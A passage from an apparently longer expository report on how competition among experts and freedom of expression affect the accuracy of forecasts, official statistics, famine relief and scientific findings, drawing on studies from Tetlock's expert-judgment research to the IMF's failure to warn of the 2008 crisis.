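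This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by changing one condition at a time. The new competitors also differed in their incentives. Jame and colleagues point out that Fitch worked much like the established agencies, while Estimize's contributors had little reason to please companies. Adding another expert who depends on the same customer may therefore achieve less than adding one who does not. This also applies to official budget forecasts when the government that pays for them would benefit from optimism.

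### Political experts and the media

Political commentators face even weaker checks, because few people record what they predicted. Before the tournaments, Tetlock recorded predictions from 284 experts in a study published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts estimated, for example, the probabilities that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, they were roughly as accurate as random guessing. Experts forecasting in their own field were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who followed the news.

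The experts' accuracy depended much more on their style of thinking than on their education, profession or political views. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, to "foxes", who combine ideas from many sources and readily change their minds. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated, although they did worse than the best statistical models. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because knowing more helped them find reasons to believe their theory.

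Experts the media consulted more often made worse forecasts and were more overconfident. A hedgehog can give a journalist a simple, confident story without the qualifications a fox tends to add. This fits Goldman and Cox's doubts about the market for ideas. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether journalists seek out overconfident people or fame makes people overconfident. Either way, competition for airtime did not select the best forecasters, whereas later tournaments identified superforecasters by scoring their forecasts.

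### Many models of one epidemic

Epidemic forecasters got much faster feedback. In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began collecting weekly forecasts from universities, companies and independent researchers. More than 90 groups eventually took part, submitting ranges as well as single figures so the Hub could check whether they were overconfident. The Hub also published a combined forecast. It first used the average of the groups' figures and later the median, which limited the influence of a single very wrong model.

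Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, examined forecasts of weekly deaths up to October 2021. The forecast that combined the models was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 individual models with regular enough forecasts to compare, about a third were no more accurate than a simple baseline in which deaths stayed at their latest level. The models' relative accuracy also varied greatly between states and over time, so a health department that picked one model because of its recent success could easily have picked the wrong one for the following month.

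The Hub gave groups no prize for beating each other, so its record is better evidence for combining many forecasts than for rivalry as an incentive. It also does not show that 90 groups were better than ten. The benefit of adding models shrinks quickly when they use similar data and methods, as the formula for correlated errors implies.

All the groups forecast poorly far ahead. Errors in forecasts of deaths twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Forecasts of new cases were less reliable even over short periods. Deaths usually follow cases by a few weeks, so forecasters could use rising case counts to predict part of a rise in deaths, but they had no equally good early sign of a rise in cases.

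Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that combined forecasts of cases were again better than most individual models, but forecasts did worst when cases were changing rapidly. Forecasters gave ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less than half the time as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the later Delta and Omicron waves.

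Combining the models could not fix this, because an average or median always lies within the range of the individual forecasts. If cases are about to double from 100,000 a week and every model predicts between 90,000 and 130,000, the combined forecast will also be far too low. A model that used different information, such as early signs of a new variant, would have helped, but it would have changed the median little as long as most of the other models predicted otherwise.

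## Free expression, official figures and government response

Freedom of expression is harder to study than competition among experts, because researchers cannot run an experiment that restricts it in some countries and not others. Instead, they have compared democracies with autocracies, Indian states that have many newspaper readers with those that have few, and a central bank committee before and after its members learned that the public would read what they said.

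### Growth figures and light seen from space

Forecasters and advisers rely on official figures, so a government that can silence its statisticians can mislead everyone who uses those figures. In an extreme case described in the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Soviet Union executed the officials who ran its 1937 census because it disliked the results.

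Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggerated growth figures by comparing reported economic growth with changes in the light that satellites record at night. Countries generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a government cannot easily fake the light. Suppose light grows by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy, but the democracy reports 3% economic growth and the autocracy reports 4%. If growth produces light in the same way in both, the autocracy is probably exaggerating. The method compares changes within each country, so it doesn't matter if one country always uses fewer street lamps. It cannot detect a government that overstates the size of its economy by the same percentage every year, because the reported growth rate would still be right.

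The study used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. It estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that had grown by 49% over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70%.

Researchers who judge forecasters against such a country's official figures will also score a prediction of 2.7% growth as perfectly accurate and a correct prediction of 2% as too low.

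The timing of the gap suggests deliberate exaggeration. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after countries became ineligible for foreign aid and so no longer gained by looking poor. Most of the gap came from the least democratic countries.

### Objections to using light

Night-time light is a poor guide to short-term economic growth. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, report that in earlier studies of China and the United States, places with 10% more light had about 10% more economic output, but a 10% rise in a place's light usually went with a rise in output of less than 1%. They also re-examined the study that made night lights popular among economists. In that study, light and worldwide yearly changes together seemed to explain 77%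 of the variation in growth within countries, but the figure fell to 21% without the contribution of the yearly changes.

One reason is that satellites now take their readings at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, after most people have gone to bed. They detect a new suburb with street lamps much more easily than a restaurant that stays open until nine. In American counties, growth was associated with increases in lit area but hardly at all with increases in brightness. Farming produces little light, so growth may be easy to see in a country that is building suburbs but almost invisible in one that achieves the same growth in output by growing more wheat.

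The relationship between economic output and light can differ between countries even when nobody falsifies the figures. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) found that local output and light rose almost in proportion in Italy and the United States but not in Indonesia, although all three countries hold competitive elections. In Indonesia, the relationship also changed with the size of the areas compared. Martinez allowed for the most obvious alternative explanations, which are differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity, but autocracies might differ in other ways.

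*Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson, 2021) describes the satellite readings from that period as blurred, uncalibrated and unable to distinguish between very bright places. Data from newer satellites predicted output in 269 European regions much better. Random errors make the link between light and growth look weaker, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) treats these errors as larger in some countries than in others. If errors accounted for 41% of the variation in light growth in democracies but only 20% in autocracies, the method would show a 35% exaggeration even if every government were honest. Such a difference in errors is possible, but it would not explain why the gap grows before elections and in bad years.

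The exact 35% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that some autocracies exaggerate. A good check would be to repeat the analysis with the corrected light series for 1992 to 2023 that Regan (2025) describes. That series predicts development in poor countries better than the uncorrected data, especially over time.

### Pressure on statisticians in democracies

Elected governments manipulate figures too. *New Data, New Results?* (Goes, 2023) mentions Argentina, Brazil and Greece, where new governments exposed their predecessors' misleading figures. A new government has access to the records and a reason to publish what it finds. Revisions can also have honest causes. Nigeria's official GDP figure rose by 89% in 2014 because statisticians updated their methods and properly counted industries such as telecommunications and film.

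Argentina also shows how rival measurements can help, though the country's many rival experts needed legal protection to publish theirs safely. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet between 2007 and 2011 and published the results in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation in these prices was close to the official rate, but in Argentina it was nearly three times as high. The government fined private economists who published their own estimates, so opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine for this, began announcing the average of those estimates each month.

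Andreas Georgiou, who took over Greece's statistics office in 2010, raised the estimate of the 2009 budget deficit to a figure that the European Union's statisticians accepted. Prosecutors then pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for publishing the figure without his board's approval.

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates of job gains in May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The commissioner does not compile the estimates, and the bureau revises them every month because many employers answer its survey late.

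The next report showed no obvious sign of intimidation. It put job growth in August at 22,000 and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. This is reassuring about the staff who produce the figures, but one report is little evidence of the longer-term effects. Officials could respond to the threat by delaying an awkward change of method or by leaving, and neither would show up as a false number. The dismissal may also make accurate figures less useful. In Morris's model of advisers under suspicion, listeners discount any advice that a biased adviser would also have given. A future commissioner who reports strong job growth may face the same doubt, even if the report is right.

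### Famine and the press

The best-known claim about free expression and government performance is that no substantial famine has occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. The economist Amartya Sen, who made the claim, said in a 1981 lecture on India that when mass starvation threatens, "the government cannot afford to fail to take prompt action" (quoted in Besley and Burgess, *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, 2002). Officials learn from newspapers what is happening, and voters learn whether officials are doing anything about it.

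Sen's argument draws on the Bengal famine of 1943, which happened under British rule. According to ThePrint, Parliament did not substantively discuss the failures in Bengal during a news blackout, and Sen thought that public criticism would have forced officials to think differently. In Sen's account, *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, ended its silence that October by publishing fierce editorials about the famine, and organised relief began within weeks. The same unelected government was in charge before and after, so elections cannot explain the change. But a good harvest in December makes it hard to say how many lives the editorials saved.

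China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, and Sen's supporters often contrast it with India's record since independence. The central government said it took too much grain from the countryside because local leaders had exaggerated their harvests. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that after the government had taken its share, rural areas as a whole still had almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent mass deaths. But more people died in the regions that grew more food per person, which did not happen in other years and which honest harvest reports might not have prevented.

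They explain this by the way the government set its quotas. It decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. For example, suppose it expects two regions to harvest 400 and 250 kg per person and plans to leave each with 200 kg. Both harvests then fall by 20%:

| | Productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
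| **Expected harvest** | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| **Quota set in advance** | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| **Actual harvest** | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| **Left for the people who grew it** | 120 kg | 150 kg |

The productive region ends up with less food, even though nobody has lied. A government that adjusted its quotas after the harvest would have taken 120 kg from the first region and nothing from the second, leaving both with 200 kg. If officials in the first region also boasted of a 450 kg harvest and the government raised the quota to match, people there would keep only 70 kg.

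Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths. They accept that officials exaggerated harvests but treat this mainly as a problem with the data, so they estimate harvests from the weather, the land and other information that officials had no reason to falsify or could easily have corrected later. Their study therefore does not measure how many people died because of false reports.

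A free press might still have helped, because the government collected the grain around November and deaths peaked the following spring. Newspapers could have reported the shortages between those dates, while the state was holding grain in reserve and exporting some of it. But leaders would also have had to be willing to change the quotas. Meng and colleagues say poor communications and political tensions made it hard for the government to respond quickly, and a free press would have addressed only part of that.

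Critics of Sen's claim cite famines under elected governments, including those in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these are exceptions depends partly on how many deaths count as a famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counts Malawi among the countries that avoided one. It also points out that Ethiopia and Eritrea avoided famine in 2002–03, though neither was democratic. Autocrats may also fear losing power, so a government can have reason to act even without a free press. If politicians provide relief to win votes, they have little reason to help a small group whose votes they don't need.

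### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Besley and Burgess tested the idea behind Sen's claim within one democracy. In their model, some politicians help disaster victims only if it improves their chances of re-election. Suppose 30% of the population is vulnerable to disasters, 60% of them are willing to vote, and those who learn that the government provided relief vote for it. In an open election, if 20% of vulnerable people learn about the relief, the government's chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. If newspapers raise this share to 50%, the chance rises by about 13 points. A politician who needs a gain of at least 10 points to justify the trouble and expense of relief would provide it only in the second case. A politician who was certain to win or lose would not provide it in either case.

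The study examined 16 states from 1958 to 1992, comparing changes within each state after removing changes that affected the whole country. When food production fell by 10%, a state with typical newspaper circulation distributed 1% more food through public shops, while a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the others distributed 2.28% more. States with more newspaper readers also spent more on relief after floods damaged crops. Average income had no clear effect on either kind of help.

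The response was small compared with the need. The average state produced about 218 kg of grain per person and distributed about 20 kg through public shops. A 10% fall in production therefore removes about 22 kg per person, and even the more responsive state replaced less than half a kilogram of it. Relief can still save lives if it reaches the hungriest people, but the study measured only how much the states provided, not who received it or how many survived.

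Besley and Burgess found that only newspapers in local languages were linked to more relief, not those in English or Hindi. They take this as a reason to doubt that other things that change along with circulation, such as education, explain the results. A general rise in education should have increased the circulation of all three kinds of newspaper. Local papers are also more likely to report a flood in the next district, and poor people are more likely to be able to read them.

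They also used changes in newspaper ownership to predict circulation, since readers seem to trust papers less when political parties own them. With this method, the estimated effect of newspapers was larger. The method works only if ownership affects relief through circulation alone, which is doubtful if parties buy newspapers in the same places where they use relief to win votes.

States also responded more strongly to bad harvests where turnout had been higher and the main parties were more evenly matched. Public shops distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them, whether or not the harvest had failed. Publicity and elections thus encouraged politicians to provide help that voters would notice, which may not always be the help people most need.

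### Separating speech from elections, income and courts

Countries with a free press usually also have fair elections, higher incomes and independent courts, and any of these could lead governments to report figures more honestly or deliver relief faster. Researchers can adjust for income, because there are rich autocracies and poor democracies. Adjusting for elections is much harder, because very few governments censor the press heavily and still risk losing power at the polls. The Freedom House ratings that Martinez used combine political rights with civil liberties, including free expression, so they cannot show which of these restrains exaggeration.

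The Indian study avoids much of this problem, because all the states shared a constitution and a national court system. But they also shared the same speech laws, so the study measures how many people read newspapers rather than how free the newspapers were. India censored its press during the 1975–77 emergency. The study cannot isolate the effect of this censorship, because its method removes changes that affected every state at once, and because the government also postponed national elections then.

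The ideal test would change only what people can safely say. Bengal in 1943 comes close, but it is a single case. A change at the US central bank came closer to isolating a different effect, which is how experts speak when they know the public will eventually hear them.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. For years its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the members learned that the staff had kept written transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the transcripts, including those of earlier meetings, after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

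Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, recorded whether members disagreed with the chairman's proposal during the discussion. Members became less likely to disagree after 1993. The committee already published its formal votes, so the change affected what members said before voting. They still had the same legal freedom to disagree, but disagreeing could now have worse consequences for them, as in the models of self-censorship.

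Open disagreement could also have declined for other reasons. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, was becoming more respected during these years, and members may simply have agreed with him more often. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) partly addressed this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have more reputation to build, whereas a change in the economy should affect everyone.

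Hansen and colleagues used software to identify the topics each member discussed. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when describing the state of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. But when debating what to do, they joined less in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the chairman's topics. The researchers also measured how often other members later took up the topics a member had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential, so better preparation seems to have outweighed the loss of candour.

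A member can influence the committee and still be wrong, however, and neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates. The value of publicity probably depends on the committee's weakness. Publicity may make unprepared members work harder, but it may also make members who know the facts even more reluctant to contradict the chairman. The five-year delay was evidently too short to prevent this reluctance from getting worse.

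## Rival schools and dissent in science

Scientists publish claims that later experiments can check, so researchers can test whether fields with more independent groups produce more reliable findings. The effect of making dissent safer is harder to measure, because scientists leave no published record of the views they withhold.

### Independent teams and drug research

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug makes a particular human gene more or less active. They used data from the LINCS L1000 programme, in which robots measured how genes in many kinds of cell responded to thousands of substances. The robots ran the same tests regardless of what scientists had published or expected. A claim passed if L1000 found an effect in the same direction, so guesses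 would pass about half the time.

Nearly nine in ten claims appeared in only one paper. Among effects that were consistent across conditions in L1000, single-paper claims had the right direction about 60% of the time, which is 19% more often than chance. The claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, had the right direction 45.5% more often than chance.

The value of additional papers depended on who wrote them. For 2,493 claims that had support from several papers, Danchev and colleagues measured how centralised the research community was, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every author wrote the same number of papers on the claim, and rises as a few authors account for a larger share. For example, if one scientist co-wrote all five papers supporting a claim, each with a different partner, the coefficient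 is 0.33.

The odds that a claim would pass were 64% lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised ones. If a claim from the least centralised community had an 80% chance of passing, one from the most centralised would have a 59% chance. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities were about 45% more likely to pass. If only a centralised community had studied a claim, it was about as likely to pass as a claim from a single paper, however many papers the community had published in support.

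The formula for correlated errors would predict this. Centralised communities tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so their papers could repeat the same mistake. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. An outsider who counted papers would therefore be most impressed by agreement in centralised communities, where it was the weakest evidence that a claim was true.

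The study shows a correlation, and the cause could partly run the other way. A large, real effect is easy to find, so many laboratories may report it, while a doubtful one may interest only the group that first announced it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between L1000 experiments, but this solves only part of the problem. They also counted only published papers, so they missed any outsiders who tried to confirm a claim, failed and did not publish.

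Keeping teams apart can also worsen their results. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes an experiment in which 733 programmers competed to write software for analysing genetic sequences. Some could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions, while others worked in isolation. The isolated programmers tried a much wider range of approaches, but those who shared did better. The problem was fairly simple, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the result might be reversed for a complex one. In Zollman's model, too, separation helps only with hard problems.

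### What happens when a star dies

Even a field with many independent teams can have one scientist whom few people want to challenge. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used software that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

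After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The overall increase of about 5% was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

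The additional papers came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. Many of the papers were influential:

| Papers by people who had never written with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| **Least cited quarter of all papers** | −3% (not significant) |
| **Most cited 1% of all papers** | +38% |
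| **Papers that cite the star's work** | +8% |
| **Papers that do not cite the star's work** | +16% |

Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a less cited one. There was weaker evidence that a star's former collaborators could keep outsiders away, for example by sitting on funding panels.

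Legal freedom of expression would not have removed this barrier, because outsiders were already free to publish. They may have expected few people in the subfield to welcome their work.

The study does not show that the dead scientists were wrong. The newcomers applied newer ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's usual questions, and rarely overturned existing beliefs. Citations measure influence rather than accuracy. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in other fields, and nobody knows what those fields lost. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared methods and assumptions. They therefore decline to draw policy conclusions.

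### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

The Soviet state gave the views of one agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, a legal monopoly. Lysenko denied that genes existed and claimed that growing conditions could change what plants passed on to their offspring. He promised to improve harvests quickly, which appealed to a government short of food. The two schools competed at first, and geneticists argued against him at public meetings in 1936 and 1939, but the Communist Party decided who won. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

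In August 1948 Lysenko announced to the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching their subject. Lysenko kept most of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964, eleven years after scientists in Britain worked out the structure of DNA. He also advised the government on farming and forestry. He believed that plants of the same species did not compete with one another, so he had foresters sow oaks in dense clusters, and many of the trees died.

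The case shows that a state can impose a false theory on a whole science for many years, even when foreign researchers have refuted it and its practical failures are visible. This is evidence against the claim that the truth always wins fairly quickly. The case also shows that debate does little good if the loser may go to prison and whoever judges the debate has already chosen a side.

The Lysenko case cannot show how often expert monopolies fail. People remember Lysenko because he was wrong, and a government that imposed a correct theory would have attracted much less attention. The Soviet government also silenced critics, closed rival laboratories, controlled all funding and arrested people at the same time, so researchers cannot separate the effect of losing rivals from the effect of losing free speech. Lysenko's effect on food production is uncertain too, because war and the forced merger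 of farms also damaged Soviet agriculture.

Soviet physicists lived under the same censorship but did outstanding work and won several Nobel Prizes. In 1949 officials planned a conference to condemn "idealist" physics, but cancelled it, reportedly because the country needed physicists to build an atomic bomb. A science can apparently thrive in an unfree country if the government lets its experts disagree about the science itself. Governments have most reason to allow this when a mistake would soon be obvious.

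### Self-censorship among scientists

In democracies, scientists who dissent are much more likely to lose a job or their colleagues' respect than to go to prison. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) review evidence on this kind of pressure in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*. They define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea "for reasons other than low scientific quality", and argue that scientists often do it themselves to protect vulnerable groups, their colleagues or their own reputations.

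In one national survey, 34% of American academics reported that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. This last category is broad enough to include someone who avoids an argument online.

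In a survey of 468 American psychology professors, those who believed that a taboo conclusion was true were more likely to keep quiet about it. Suppose 40 of 100 experts believe a claim. If half of them stay silent but only a tenth of the other 60 do, the public will hear from 20 believers and 54 doubters. Support will appear to be 27% instead of 40%, even though nobody has lied. The believers may be mistaken, but outsiders who rely on expert opinion will still misjudge how divided the experts are.

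People who feel silenced may be more willing than others to answer a survey about it. In a 2023 survey in New Zealand, 53% of the academics who replied did not feel free to state controversial or unpopular opinions. Ben Gray, who with Ben Darlow had criticised an article by Clark and colleagues, complained officially about the survey's credibility because so few people had responded. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) accept that the survey may have over- or underestimated the problem. If only 20% of academics did not feel free to state such opinions, but they were four times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up half of the replies.

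Recorded cases avoid this problem but have others. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, counted 486 attempts to punish scholars for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. Some of its staff helped to write the 2023 review. American universities employ more than a million academics, so such cases are rare. But the count misses scholars who stay silent because of a threat, since no one then tries to punish them. When the economist Roland Fryer found no racial difference in whom American police shot, colleagues warned him that publishing would ruin his career. People know about the warning because he published anyway.

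### Filtering or suppression

Science also depends on turning away bad work, as Polanyi argued. A reader who had to consider every claim about perpetual motion would have little time for anything else. Clark and colleagues agree that rejecting a paper for failing to meet ordinary standards is not censorship, but note that people who write poor papers may sincerely believe reviewers have censored them. Several scientists who disputed mainstream views on Covid-19 have complained of censorship, and it is difficult to tell from one rejected paper whether they are right.

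Researchers can test for bias in review by submitting work that differs only in its conclusion or subject. In one experiment that Clark and colleagues describe, ethics boards were more likely to reject a proposal to study discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal to study discrimination against women or minorities. The boards gave reasonable objections, such as a small sample, so any single rejection would have looked like ordinary quality control, but they did not apply those objections consistently.

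Clark and colleagues suggest testing journals with manuscripts that have the same methods but opposite results. They also note that competition between scientists corrects bias only when the competitors want different things. If reviewers at ten journals all dislike a conclusion, an author gains little from being able to submit to all ten.

Darlow and Gray reply that some restrictions prevent harm, and that such restrictions would be unnecessary if vulnerable groups took part in research about themselves. Neither side has good evidence about the consequences. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harms and benefits of scientific censorship. The surveys therefore show that many scientists censor themselves, but not how much less reliable this makes science.

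### Rivals who design a test together

Even when rival schools can speak freely, each may run experiments that suit its own theory. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count against each side. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the method to the 1980s. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed it as an alternative to repeated critiques and replies.

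The largest example concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, which supporters locate mainly at the back of the brain. Zimmer (2025) reports in *The New York Times* that planning for a joint test of the theories began in 2018. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory.

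Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The two sides had agreed on the experiment, their predictions, the criteria for passing or failing and the weight of each prediction. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Brain scans and magnetic sensors recorded the responses of most participants, while 34 epilepsy patients had electrodes inside their skulls.

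| What the test examined | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the brain holds information about an image** | The front is necessary | The back is best, and the front adds nothing | Both held the type of image, but only the back clearly held which way a face was turned |
| **How an experience lasts** | Bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A burst at the front when the image appeared but not when it disappeared; some lasting activity at the back |
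| **Which areas act together** | Brief links between the front and areas that recognise images | Lasting synchrony within the back | Some brief links to the front, but only on a second measure; no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory therefore failed on a prediction that its supporters had accepted as important. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain this, because electrodes there detected strong responses when images appeared, and electrodes elsewhere detected responses when images disappeared. Limited coverage could more plausibly explain the missing synchrony, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for that prediction.

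Neither side abandoned its theory. In replies published with the results, Tononi's side argued that the back of the brain had proved sufficient for conscious experience, and Dehaene's side argued that the burst at the front was the signal it had expected. Supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, according to the 2026 article *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that supporters could change the location and keep the central idea, because the experiment tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness. They gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

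The argument was less polite outside the collaboration. In September 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Supporters of the theory could see the letter as an attempt to exclude a rival, while the signatories could see it as a warning to the public about poor science.

The test still gave better evidence to bystanders, the people Mill expected to benefit from debate between partisans. Supporters of the two theories have also continued to work together, and some from each side co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes further tests in monkeys and mice.

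Narrower disputes can end in agreement. Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023 they analysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and concluded that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Kahneman and Killingsworth already agreed on what to measure, unlike rival theorists of consciousness.

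The consciousness test took seven years from planning to publication, far too long for most policy decisions, and no experiment can settle a dispute about values. McQueen and Müller propose a version for arguments that experiments cannot resolve, including arguments about policy proposals. The critic first has to state the strongest form of the proposal to its defender's satisfaction. The critic then develops objections, which the defender checks for misunderstandings. The exchange succeeds only if the defender has to revise the proposal or needs a new argument to save it. McQueen and Müller developed the method in two projects on each other's theories in philosophy and physics, where no policymaker was waiting for an answer.

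## Official inquiries into advice from a single channel

Governments often cannot wait for rival experts to agree on a test, so they ask one body what the experts think. Official investigators have examined two such bodies in detail. One team asked why the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. In three reports, British investigators examined whether ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. These investigators could read private documents and question the people involved, which outside researchers can rarely do.

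### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The IMF lends to governments that run short of money and reviews its members' economies, usually once a year. Its economists comment on each other's drafts, but the IMF then publishes a single assessment, often called the house view. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examines the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007. The office operates independently of the IMF's management. Its evaluators studied published and internal documents and interviewed staff, government officials and people outside the IMF. They expected the IMF to have warned about the weaknesses behind the crisis, but not to have predicted when it would come.

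The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's summary *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) reports that the IMF did not warn its members adequately and that its main message was overconfident. For example, the assets of Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's annual economic output in 2003 to almost ten times output in 2007, yet the IMF's review that year still called Iceland's prospects "enviable". Iceland's three big banks all collapsed in October 2008. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF expected no harm to the financial system even after American house prices began to fall. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) reproduces the evaluators' finding that the IMF's managers were still confident in the summer of 2008 that the United States had "avoided a hard landing".

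The evaluators put much of this down to groupthink, premature agreement in a group that discourages members from raising doubts. They also blamed "intellectual capture", in which IMF economists deferred too readily to the officials whose policies they were reviewing. The economists relied mainly on traditional models of the whole economy, which largely left out risks inside the financial system, so they tended to overlook the same risks.

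Many IMF staff were also afraid of contradicting their supervisors, management or the government under review, and several senior people thought that strong contrarian views could ruin a career. Staff had noticed that nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputation predicts this kind of caution.

These interviews took place after the crisis, when economists who had no doubts in 2006 might have preferred to remember having doubts and keeping quiet. Records from the time are better evidence, and they show that some IMF economists did speak up. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued in a public speech that changes in finance had made a catastrophic collapse more likely. He was free to give this warning, but nobody at the IMF had to respond to it, and the IMF's main forecasts did not reflect it. Its financial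 stability reports mentioned several of the dangers, but only in general terms, and their overall message was reassuring.

It is less clear that rival advisers would have helped. According to VoxEU, the IMF's views on the United States paralleled those of the Federal Reserve, so a government that consulted both would have heard the same mistaken view from each. Most banks, rating agencies and private forecasters also missed the crisis, although they competed with each other. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had warned for years about rising debt and asset prices, and governments largely ignored it.

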